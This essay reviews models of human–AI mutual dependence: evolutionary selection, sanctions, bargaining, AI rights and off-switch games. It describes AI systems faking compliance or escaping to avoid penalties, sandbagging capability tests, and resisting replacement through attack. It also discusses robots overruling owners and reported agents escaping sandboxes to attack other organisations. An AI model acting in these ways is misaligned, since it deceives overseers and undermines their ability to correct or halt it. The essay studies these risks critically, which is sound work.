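People can also punish unhelpful systems, for example by refusing to deploy them or by cutting their computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI in a version of the model with no shared failures. One ignores people's demands, one complies, one avoids penalties by faking compliance, and one avoids them by running where people can't reach it. In their example, complying slows a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge 10 per cent of compliant systems and 10 per cent of openly non-compliant ones. The table gives each kind's growth relative to a system with no such slowdown and no penalties.

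| Growth lost as a penalty | Ignores demands | Complies | Fakes compliance | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A 10 per cent penalty is too small to make compliance worthwhile. At 90 per cent, faking does best, because inspectors wrongly punish one compliant system in ten and each punishment is so severe. Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

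The upper limit depends on the assumption that inspectors never catch a fake. If they caught one in ten, compliance would do best at every penalty above about 12 per cent. In this example, people would gain more from slightly better detection than from much harsher punishment.

A model can give a false impression of good behaviour without intending to deceive anyone. If some models happen to behave well only in situations that look like tests, and inspectors keep whatever passes, those models will spread. As evidence that pressure can have this effect, Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. However, this happened during the training of individual models, not through competition between model families.

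### How strong do sanctions have to be?

Mohseni reaches a similar problem from a simpler starting point. In his model, an aligned variant of an AI leaves people a share $x_a$ of its resources, a misaligned variant leaves them nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if the expected sanction is smaller than the aligned variants' generosity:

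$\sigma q < x_a$

Suppose aligned variants leave people 20 per cent of what they have and keep 80. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take half of what each one has, the expected sanction is 25 per cent. Misaligned variants then keep 75 per cent on average, less than aligned ones, so they die out. If monitors catch only 30 per cent of them, the expected sanction falls to 15 per cent, so misaligned variants keep 85 per cent on average and take over.

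The more an aligned AI gives people, the harder it is to protect from competition. If it left them half of its resources, the expected sanction would have to be at least 50 per cent. People therefore have a reason to prefer AI that makes them well off with little sacrifice, by making their resources more productive, over AI that makes large sacrifices for them.

Recruiting the monitors from the AI population would be risky, because misaligned monitors wouldn't report anyone. In the first case above, the expected sanction of 25 per cent shrinks as misaligned variants become more common. Once they make up more than 20 per cent of the population, the expected sanction falls below the 20 per cent that aligned variants give away, and misaligned variants spread until they replace the rest.

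One well-meaning AI can't make up for the others either. Mohseni considers several AIs that all care about people to some degree. Each would rather another AI supported people, since they all value the result whoever provides it. The most caring ones give the most, so they grow the slowest and have less and less to give. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below the pre-AI baseline.

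He also simulates a gradual change from AI that needs people to AI that doesn't. With a fixed mix of variants, people fall below the baseline about 75 per cent of the way through this change. When variants compete, people do so at 68 per cent with slow selection and at 29 per cent with fast selection.

Sanctions can work even against an AI that doesn't need people, if someone can still take its resources away. But in Lo and Zhao's model without ordinary rewards, people have nothing to offer an AI that can repair itself well enough. Rewards and sanctions both fail if nobody can tell which systems deserve them.

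Mohseni's result assumes that variants which keep more resources spread faster. AI systems don't currently spread that way. A chatbot doesn't own the money it earns, and Anthropic decides how many copies of Claude to run.

### Breeding or natural selection?

For this reason Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI to farm animals and pets. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people similarly decide which AI systems to train and release. GPT-5 didn't evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Breeders can also select for unselfish behaviour. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds are gentle as a result.

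OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less reliable at respecting limits, looks like domestication. But customers want the persistence that the model also showed, and selecting for persistence could make models less reliable at respecting limits, just as breeders who select for one trait can get another along with it. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible.

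They also doubt that AI has families the way animals do. Selection works most clearly when offspring inherit from a few parents with small changes. AI companies borrow one another's methods and redesign large parts of their systems at once. A good safety technique or a bad habit could therefore spread through the whole industry even if the family that first used it never outgrew the others. Both models assume much neater lines of descent.

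Mohseni agrees that developers' choices are more like domestication, and he counts retiring a misaligned model as a sanction. If developers withdraw every misaligned variant they detect, $\sigma$ is 1, and in the earlier case they need to detect only a little over one in five of those variants. The objection therefore suggests that people currently have a strong influence on the selection the models describe, more than it refutes the models. How long that influence lasts depends partly on what developers can see. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and AI developers likewise have to choose by test results and observed behaviour.

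The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with animals is too comforting. Farmers select for things like the taste of milk, which don't affect their control over the cow, while developers select for intelligence, which might affect their control over AI. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that can write code and search the internet has many more ways to get round a restriction.

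Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that nobody was in charge of medieval crops either, since thousands of farmers chose their own seed. He thinks such a variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. This is a good argument against expecting every system to become selfish, but one variety that spreads without anyone's permission is enough to cause trouble.

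The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. They also argue that natural selection could make AI selfish only if AI gradually became more selfish over many generations without its designers noticing and selecting against it. The first argument is somewhat weaker if, like the fakes in Lo and Zhao's model, a system can pass inspections without planning to. But it is still reasonable to doubt that such a trend could continue unnoticed for long.

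Boudry does think that AI systems will plausibly "go feral" one day and reproduce without supervision, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. Attempts to destroy them would then favour those hardest to destroy, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the magazine version of his essay, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He expects a long arms race rather than the end of the world, because people have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe. That record is encouraging, but computer viruses can't earn money or work out what the people fighting them will do next.

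Feral AI might stay helpful for a while. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs still wag their tails, because people bred their ancestors. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when people stop controlling which AI systems reproduce but still favour helpful ones when they make repairs. Averaged over the first human generation after that change, at least 87 per cent of AI behaviour was helpful, although selection was pushing the figure towards a level between 20 and 48 per cent. Getting close to that level typically took 600 to 2,200 training cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year.

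AI technology would change so much in that time that the model's long-run percentages are poor forecasts. The delay would also make a mistake hard to notice. People could give up control, see AI systems behave well for decades, and conclude that the decision had been safe, while the helpful families slowly declined.

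## What would lasting mutual dependence require?

Most types of human cell contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. Mohseni points out that most of the mitochondria's genes moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the cell control over the mitochondria. This unequal relationship has lasted because the cell needs what mitochondria do and they can no longer live anywhere else.

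One essential service can be enough to keep the weaker partner in such a partnership, but only until the stronger one finds another source. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, for example, lost its mitochondrion. It lives without oxygen and gets its energy in other ways. Related organisms still have shrunken mitochondria, apparently because these help build small clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. An ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* picked up bacterial genes that did the same job, so it no longer needed a mitochondrion.

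Farm horses lost their place faster. American farmers bred horses and mules to pull ploughs and wagons, and after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, most of that population disappeared. This happened because farmers stopped breeding them, not because anyone turned against horses. People keep most of today's horses for sport or because they love them, so affection protected some horses after the need had gone, though far fewer.

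Chickens now outnumber people several times over. Biologists who measure success by number of descendants can call domestication a mutualism, because chickens benefit as well as people. But many of those chickens live only a few weeks, in crowded sheds. If people became the domesticated partner of AI, their numbers could grow while their lives got worse.

In each of these cases the weaker partner stayed because the stronger one needed it, controlled it or was fond of it. Soybeans show how a partner can protect itself. Bacteria in their roots turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues stopped the bacteria in some root nodules from doing this. The plants apparently cut the oxygen supply to those nodules, and the bacteria there multiplied less. A soybean can protect itself because it supplies something the bacteria need and responds differently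 to nodules that don't provide nitrogen.

### Could people and AI become one organism?

Mitochondria and their hosts eventually merged into a single organism. In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could likewise become one evolutionary individual. An evolutionary individual is a whole whose parts reproduce together, so natural selection favours the wholes that do best. A liver cell, for example, gains nothing in the long run by outgrowing its neighbours, because its genes reach the next generation only if the body has children.

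People and AI don't reproduce together today. Children don't inherit their parents' chatbots, and OpenAI can train its next model whether or not its users have children. A merger might begin if each assistant learned from one family, was passed from parents to children, and became so useful that no family could manage without one. Families with good assistants might then raise more children, and copies of those assistants would spread with them.

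This would bind the two sides more closely than any contract. But selection would favour whatever made the pair successful, which might not be good for the humans. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria, and those in humans have kept only 37 genes of their own.

### Something people can withhold

If people and AI remain separate, people need to supply something that AI can't get elsewhere and be able to stop supplying it. People now supply repairs, chips and electricity, but keeping AI dependent on them for these will be hard once robots can do the work.

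In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chinese philosopher Xia Yonghong (2025) proposes making people and AI depend on each other by design. They would have complementary skills and live in different places, so that they competed less. AI might prefer deserts, for example, while people kept the sunny plains. People would generate the electricity that AI runs on. Developers would have to avoid building a superintelligence that was more versatile than people or could produce everything it needed.

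This would meet the condition as long as everyone complied. But a company could save money by letting robots run its power stations, and one self-sufficient AI population would be enough to end the arrangement. It is also hard to predict which skills will stay human. So far, writing poems has been easier to automate than sweeping floors, whereas Xia suggests that machines could sweep floors and carry bricks while people write poems and do philosophy.

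Mohseni cites the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. A patient may well pay more for a human nurse, even if a robot is just as skilled. That gives the nurse leverage over the patient, but an AI that doesn't value human company would lose nothing if she went on strike.

### Knowing what an AI can do

People also have to know which systems to reward and when to stop developing new ones. Rewards do little good if they often go to the wrong systems, and an AI may have reason to make itself hard to judge.

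In Mohseni's model of this problem, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they couldn't tell whether it was aligned. An AI that shows what it can do therefore gets nothing. It can pretend to be weaker, at a cost $\zeta$, and inspectors will see through this with probability $\eta$. If being allowed to continue is worth $V$ to the AI, it does better to hide its ability when

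$\zeta < (1-\eta)V$

If $V$ is 10 and the chance of detection is 60 per cent (invented figures), hiding its ability makes sense for an AI when doing so lowers its payoff by less than 4. This is true even of an aligned AI if it wants to continue, perhaps because it expects to do a lot of good. So a low score doesn't show that an AI is weak, and catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't show that it is misaligned. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are fairly rare, since people would stop trusting low scores if such AIs were common.

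Researchers have shown that they can get language models to deliberately do badly on capability tests. Mohseni therefore advises against using capability alone to decide whether to halt an AI. A regulator could instead let a capable system continue if it had reported its abilities honestly and passed other checks. This would give honest systems a reason to be open, but the rule would still depend on good inspectors because dishonest systems would have a reason to fake the other checks.

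### Promises that outlast a shift in power

Even if both sides fully understand their situation, a promise from the side that is growing stronger may give the other side little assurance. Mohseni studies this problem using two rounds of bargaining. After the first round, people can halt the development of more independent AI and keep the terms they have. If they don't halt it, the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position. The figures in this example are invented.

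| What happens after the first round | People's welfare | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| People halt development | 0.7 | 2 |
| Development continues without a binding promise | 0.5 | 10 |
| Development continues with a binding promise | 0.8 | 9 |

Without a binding promise, people halt, because halting gives them 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the AI could guarantee people 0.8, both sides would be better off, with the AI producing 9 rather than 2. But once it was stronger, the AI could break its promise and produce 10. People know this, so they halt even if the AI intends to keep its promise.

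A penalty could make the AI keep its promise if the AI would lose more than the 1 unit it would gain by breaking it. If people had only an even chance of imposing the penalty, it would have to be more than 2 units. The AI's developer might deposit some computing power with a third party, who would release it only while the AI kept the promise. But if the AI's output later grew tenfold, it could gain 10 units by breaking the promise, and the original deposit would be far too small. The third party would also have to withstand an AI that might be able to outwit it.

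The terms of the promise are negotiable, and people will get better ones if they bargain while they can still halt development. So far, little exists to make such a promise reliable. A company can train a model to keep a commitment, but it can also retrain the model, and the next model may not honour what the last one agreed to.

Care could replace the penalty. In the example, an AI would keep its promise voluntarily if its alignment was above about 0.77 on Mohseni's scale from 0 to 1. But partial care can make things worse. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, if the AI had no alignment, people halted in 65 per cent of the later situations he tried even though both sides could have done better by going on. If its alignment was 0.8, they did so in 86 per cent, because the more caring AI gave them such a good deal in the first round that they had more to lose by going on. These wasteful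 halts disappeared only when alignment rose above about 0.995.

### Contract and property rights for AI

People face the same problem when they make promises to AI. A company may promise not to delete a system, but the system has little reason to believe this if the company would gain by breaking its word. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein therefore think AI should have legal rights, to make people safer. Their proposal concerns future systems that can make long-term plans and have goals that conflict with people's.

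Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect a company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The old system would have a reason to resist, which would give people a reason to act first. They describe this with a payoff table in which "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and only the order of the payoffs matters.

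| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | Each gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

People and AI would both be better off at peace, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish a disobedient AI wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down.

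A right not to be deleted can give both people and AI a reason not to fight, but only with some payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the right makes obedience worth 1,500 to the AI, even though people still make it work mainly for them. The AI prefers this to fighting, which would bring it 1,000. People get 3,500, so they prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can work. People would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it from fighting, which would leave them with at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone. People also give something up every day the right lasts, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

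Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. They have in mind ordinary deals, where people might give an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and each one leaves both sides a little better off. They don't propose a contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

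After enough deals, peace may be worth more to each side than victory. Suppose future trade raised the value of peace for each side by 2,500, from 3,000 to 5,500 (the 2,500 is my own example, and any number above 2,000 would work). Peace would then be worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so neither side would want to start a war against a peaceful partner. But each would still have to trust the other not to attack first, because fighting back would still be better than being defenceless.

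Salib and Goldstein compare this to the small fish that feed safely inside the mouths of predators while cleaning them. The comparison also suggests how the arrangement could end, since a predator that no longer needed cleaning would have less reason not to swallow the fish. In the example, if the value of future trade fell from 2,500 to 1,500, peace would be worth 4,500 and attacking would again be the better option.

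They make an exception for AI systems powerful enough to defeat humanity reliably, which may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They argue that this exception may cover fewer systems than it seems to, because comparative advantage could make people useful even to a superintelligence. Mohseni replies that the gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as AI becomes independent of them. Rights could therefore keep the peace, perhaps for a long time, but not indefinitely by themselves.

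Property rights for AI could also bring the end of mutual dependence closer. An AI that can own property can buy a solar plant and repair robots. Each purchase might be legal and good for the seller, but together they could remove the AI's need to trade.

One practical problem is that if a million copies of a model are running, it isn't clear whether one copy's contract binds the rest. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems. Another problem is that a company would have less reason to pay to train a system that could keep what it earned. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, covers whether companies could profit from AIs with rights.

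### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law even after people had little left to sell. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he asked readers to imagine choosing a country to live in. They would care less about whether the locals shared their values than about whether they could trade with them and be safe from theft. He argued that once robots are far more capable than people, the choice will be more like picking a country to retire to. If the law there protects people's property, they can live on what they own without jobs.

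His best argument is that AI systems will need law among themselves. If the same law settles their disputes and protects people's savings, they may hesitate to rob people, since that could make every other owner nervous. This would give people some protection even from AI systems that didn't care about them.

But a legal system can protect most owners while excluding a few. American courts enforced contracts between settlers while the government broke treaties with Native Americans and took their land. AI systems could similarly agree that property rights apply only to AI, and it would be easy to distinguish AI from people. Retired people also have votes and children to help protect them, and the workers around them expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems don't expect to become human pensioners.

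Mohseni points out that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If an AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. Building each AI so that it can't break the law is a form of alignment. The risk has a precedent in human governments, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on their taxes. Shared law is still worth having early, while people can help write it and impose serious consequences for breaking it, but it is much less convincing as a replacement for AI that cares about people.

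### A mother's care

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that people should aim for AI that cares for them as a mother cares for her baby, because otherwise it will replace them. He said that a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

A baby can't pay or punish its mother, and she could manage without it. Hinton's comparison therefore fits the case where AI no longer needs people, which is also where arguments from trade are weakest. But mothers' feelings came from evolution, which favoured parents who looked after children carrying their genes, not from ratings or written principles. Even so, some parents neglect their children. Hinton said he wasn't sure how to build anything similar into AI.

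The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her criticism seems right about the goal, because a good mother overrules a toddler who wants to play with a knife, but most adults don't want an AI to overrule them whenever it thinks it knows better. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI to trying to instil human values. But cooperation with an AI that doesn't care about people lasts only while both sides gain from it, so his approach doesn't help with the case that worries Hinton.

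An AI might also care about something that merely resembles people's welfare, such as how happy they say they are in surveys. Mohseni shows how this weakens its alignment. If only a fraction $\psi$ of what the AI cares about reflects people's real welfare, and nothing it gives them affects the rest, an AI with alignment $\alpha$ bargains as if its alignment were

$\dfrac{\alpha\psi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\psi}$

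An AI with an alignment of 0.9 whose measure is half right behaves like one with an alignment of about 0.82. If the measure is only a tenth right, its effective alignment drops to 0.47. An AI that cares about people therefore also has to understand what is good for them and let them tell it when it is wrong.

### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI needs to care less about people if it doesn't want everything they have. Mohseni's model allows for this by letting extra resources become less valuable to the AI as it gets more of them. If $m$ is what one more unit is worth to an AI that has left people just enough to match their lives before AI, compared with what it would be worth to an insatiable AI, the alignment needed when the AI has all the bargaining power is

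$\alpha^* = \dfrac{\kappa m}{\kappa m + u_H'(x_h)}$

As before, $\kappa$ is the AI's capability and $u_H'(x_h)$ is how much people gain from a little more at that point. With $\kappa = 200$ and the earlier value $u_H'(x_h) = 1.84$, an insatiable AI ($m = 1$) needs an alignment of 0.99. If one more unit is worth only a hundredth as much to the AI ($m = 0.01$), 0.52 is enough. An AI that has all it wants ($m = 0$) loses nothing by leaving people the rest, so almost any degree of care for them is enough.

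Developers already give AI systems many limited tasks, such as repairing a piece of software or booking a flight. But an AI can still go to extremes to achieve a limited goal. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were only trying to do well on a test. A goal that can be satisfied helps more if the AI also stops when the job is good enough, instead of using every available server to become slightly more certain of success. Companies may not want this, since an agent that keeps looking for ways to raise profits is worth more to them than one that stops once profits match last year's.

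### Conditional mutualism under governance

No single condition is enough, so it makes sense to try combining them. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes one combination, "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI would develop together while institutions made sure that both benefited and that mistakes could be undone. Chakraborty offers this as an alternative to obedience, the ideal behind Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because people's orders can be incomplete or conflict.

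The proposal has six principles:

- AI can learn and adapt within limits that people set. It might reorganise a warehouse but not rewrite the safety rules.
- Both sides should gain.
- When the outcome is uncertain, AI should prefer actions that people can pause or reverse.
- AI shouldn't manipulate people or make them emotionally dependent.
- People should be able to find out why an AI made an important decision about them, and to challenge it.
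- Developers, the organisations that use AI, governments and the public should share the work of oversight.

Chakraborty also turns the idea into a mathematical model, in which society moves towards higher values of

$J = w_1 S + w_2 U + w_3 R + w_4 D - w_5 C$

where $S$ is safety, $U$ the benefit to both sides, $R$ reversibility, $D$ the AI's freedom to develop, $C$ conflict, and each $w$ a weight. Simulations of a simpler version compared three levels of governance.

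| Governance | Coexistence score | AI domination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.99 | 0 | 0.06 |
| None | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Excessive | 0.35 | 0 | 0.21 |

Chakraborty tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. About 52 per cent led to coexistence and 40 per cent to AI domination, while the rest stalled with little benefit to anyone. Domination mostly followed when AI was already highly developed at the start, which fits the advice to settle terms early.

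The results depend heavily on how Chakraborty set up the model. The coexistence score counts AI development as good in itself, so strict governance lowers the score partly by definition. The proofs assume that society as a whole always moves towards a higher $J$, so an AI that would gain from lowering $J$, for instance by starting a conflict, has no way to do so in the model. The score also doesn't measure whether people are better off than they were before AI. Chakraborty says the simulations are stylised and don't measure any real society.

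The principles are more useful than the numbers. A government could require hospitals to keep a way of reversing an AI's decisions, or give rejected job applicants the right to an explanation, before anyone settles the theory. But the proposal assumes that AI depends on people for energy, maintenance and legal permission, and doesn't explain what would make a self-sufficient AI follow the six principles.

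### Would it be fair to keep an AI dependent?

Several of these ideas work better if people deliberately prevent AI from becoming independent. This raises questions of fairness to AI systems only if they have interests of their own, which they might. Philosophers disagree about whether having interests requires consciousness, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, or just goals, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines.

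One reason to keep AI dependent on people is that if they let a system run its own chip factories and turn out to be wrong about its values, they may not be able to correct the mistake. Dependence is also gentler than some alternatives, such as deleting every system that people aren't sure about. And dependence isn't unfair in itself. People depend on farmers and surgeons, and in Xia's plan people and AI would each do well only if the other did.

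The objection is that people would be creating a need in AI so that they could use that need. Depending on an employer for wages isn't necessarily mistreatment, but an employer who locks away an employee's passport is treating her badly. Xia's own principles support both sides of this argument. Under them, people should recognise that an AI has value in itself, and not merely as a tool, but should also make sure that it can never do without people.

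People also have a poor record with those who can't fight back or leave. Salib and Goldstein mention factory farming, which continues on a huge scale even though many animals can suffer. In their example of an AI with no rights except basic protections, people are safe only while they exploit it. If people became kinder and left it alone, the AI would do better by attacking. That would give people a reason to keep treating AI badly even if they came to regret it.

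Developers might try to avoid the problem by training AI to be content with its dependence, so that it has no unmet wishes. This would be a good solution if contentment is all that matters. But the developers would have chosen the AI's wishes for their own convenience, and a servant brought up to want only what suits its master isn't obviously free. If it also matters how someone came to be content, the training would make the unfairness harder to see.

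Salib and Goldstein avoid much of this debate by arguing that AI systems should have contract and property rights because this would make people safer, whether or not the systems can suffer. They expect the same rights to protect any interests the systems do have. But AI could use those rights to buy what it needs to stop depending on people, which Xia wants to prevent. People may have to choose between an arrangement that is fairer to AI and one that preserves human leverage for longer.

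As long as nobody can reliably check an AI's values, keeping it from running its own power supply seems defensible. Threatening it with deletion to get more work out of it is much harder to defend, if it has interests at all. The restriction on its power supply would be fairer if it had a set review date and a judge other than the company that profits from the AI's work. The AI would then have to trust people to relax the restriction when the time came, even though they might gain by keeping it.

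## How does mutual dependence compare with human control and with replacement?

Many people who build AI expect to give it orders rather than bargain with it. Others think that any period of bargaining would end in a world that runs without people. One way to compare these views with mutual dependence is to ask who would have the authority to make decisions and who would have a reason to care how people fare.

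### Control by setting the goals

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people in every domain, but he isn't worried. He told TIME in 2024 that AI systems "will be subservient to us" because people set their goals. He thinks those who fear otherwise confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In his view, people have that wish because they evolved in groups with hierarchies, while orangutans, which aren't social, lack it. He says nobody would build a wish to dominate into a machine because the machine wouldn't sell.

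In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares people and AI in science to PhD advisers and their students. The AI may be the better researcher, but "we will still be their boss". He also notes that a PhD is meant to make the student autonomous, and that good research managers choose a direction and then get out of the way. The comparison is therefore less comforting than it sounds, because a manager like that has authority over the work without knowing much about how the staff are doing it.

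An AI can also cause harm without wanting to dominate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's response to such incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the leaky sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to contain them. He is right that OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software and had contained them badly. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task.

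LeCun's promise concerns machines that don't exist yet. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable "by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants the architecture itself to limit what a system can do, with limits ranging from subservience and empathy to rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. The knife rule is easy to state, but subservience and empathy are much harder to write into a machine, and people would rely on them in situations that no rule covers.

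Human control also raises the question of which people are in control. Mohseni points out that if AI stays a tool, everyone else's fate depends on how much the people who control it care about them. LeCun's answer to a bad owner is "my good AI against your bad AI", much as societies rely on police and armies. TIME's interviewer objected that police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons. His example shows that a country can function without a complete monopoly on force, but it doesn't prove that the good side always has the better weapons.

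### A machine that isn't sure what people want

Stuart Russell agrees that people will set the goals, and he thinks the danger lies there because people can't state everything they care about. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he compares the problem to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

He proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out unsure what they are and learns from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues, explains why such a machine would let people switch it off. Let $U$ be how good an action would be for a person, with 0 for doing nothing. A machine that simply acts can expect $E[U]$. If it lets a well-informed person decide, it can expect

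$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$

because the person will stop it whenever the action would do harm.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. There is a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish, which would make throwing them out worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance that they are old family letters, which would make it worth −20. Throwing them out is therefore worth 1 on average. Asking first is worth 7, because the owner would rescue the letters. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, and if the owner reaches for the switch, the robot gains evidence that the papers are letters.

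This works less well if the owner makes mistakes. The table uses the same invented payoffs and assumes the owner makes the wrong decision equally often in both cases.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

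The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes its owner can make before the robot overrules them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational. If the human's reasoning is limited, the machine leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about what the human wants, and even that uncertainty may not be enough.

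A machine that really knows what people want could serve them better by ignoring their mistakes, as it would with the family letters if the robot is right. But a machine can be confident and wrong, and then people would lose the switch just when they needed it. Russell's machine also isn't really an alternative to alignment, because it defers to people out of wanting what is good for them, and someone has to succeed in building that in. Today's chatbots don't meet his description, since their makers train them on ratings and rewarded tasks.

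### What developers can still stop

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly used their authority over AI by pausing some of its training. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and had kept its largest planned run of reward-based training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got past a network filter, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools.

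So the people in charge could stop and did, even though this delayed products worth a great deal of money. This is better evidence for human control than any argument about orangutans. But a pause at the developer's own data centre is the easy case. It doesn't show what would happen if a system tried to prevent the pause, or if a hospital couldn't do without the system. Both companies also stopped only after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

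Companies also have less incentive to pause than the pauses suggest, because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised the need to slow down, and that LeCun opposes it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that improves itself without constraint, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He thinks society should refuse a "handover" to AI, and that the whole industry would probably have to change course to avoid one. All of these men have companies or products to promote, so their forecasts deserve less weight than what the companies did.

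### Replacement all at once

In the sudden version of replacement, AI removes people once it has the machinery to manage without them. LeCun told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that this can't happen. He said AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will appear overnight and rule everyone. 박 also quotes him as saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

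Gradual progress would help, because people would have time to notice problems and fix them. But an AI's behaviour can change quickly even if its abilities grow slowly, and an AI that did better by waiting would have good reason to look cooperative until it was ready. The stronger objection to sudden replacement is that it requires an AI that wants people gone, or at least doesn't mind, and that can reliably defeat them, while gradual replacement requires neither that motive nor that ability.

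### Replacement by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. They say governments, markets and culture serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems have always needed people to do the work, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

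A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is one reason many states built schools and extended the vote, and why even dictators need some popular support. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies, and machines did the policing, a government could neglect its citizens at much less risk to itself. Markets would change in a similar way. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers, who spend it on things people want. If that income went to the owners of machines, or in effect to the machines, companies would make what those buyers wanted instead.

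In culture, people are protected because ideas depend on humans to hold and spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. It could last longer if AI systems wrote, spread and acted on it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training text, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

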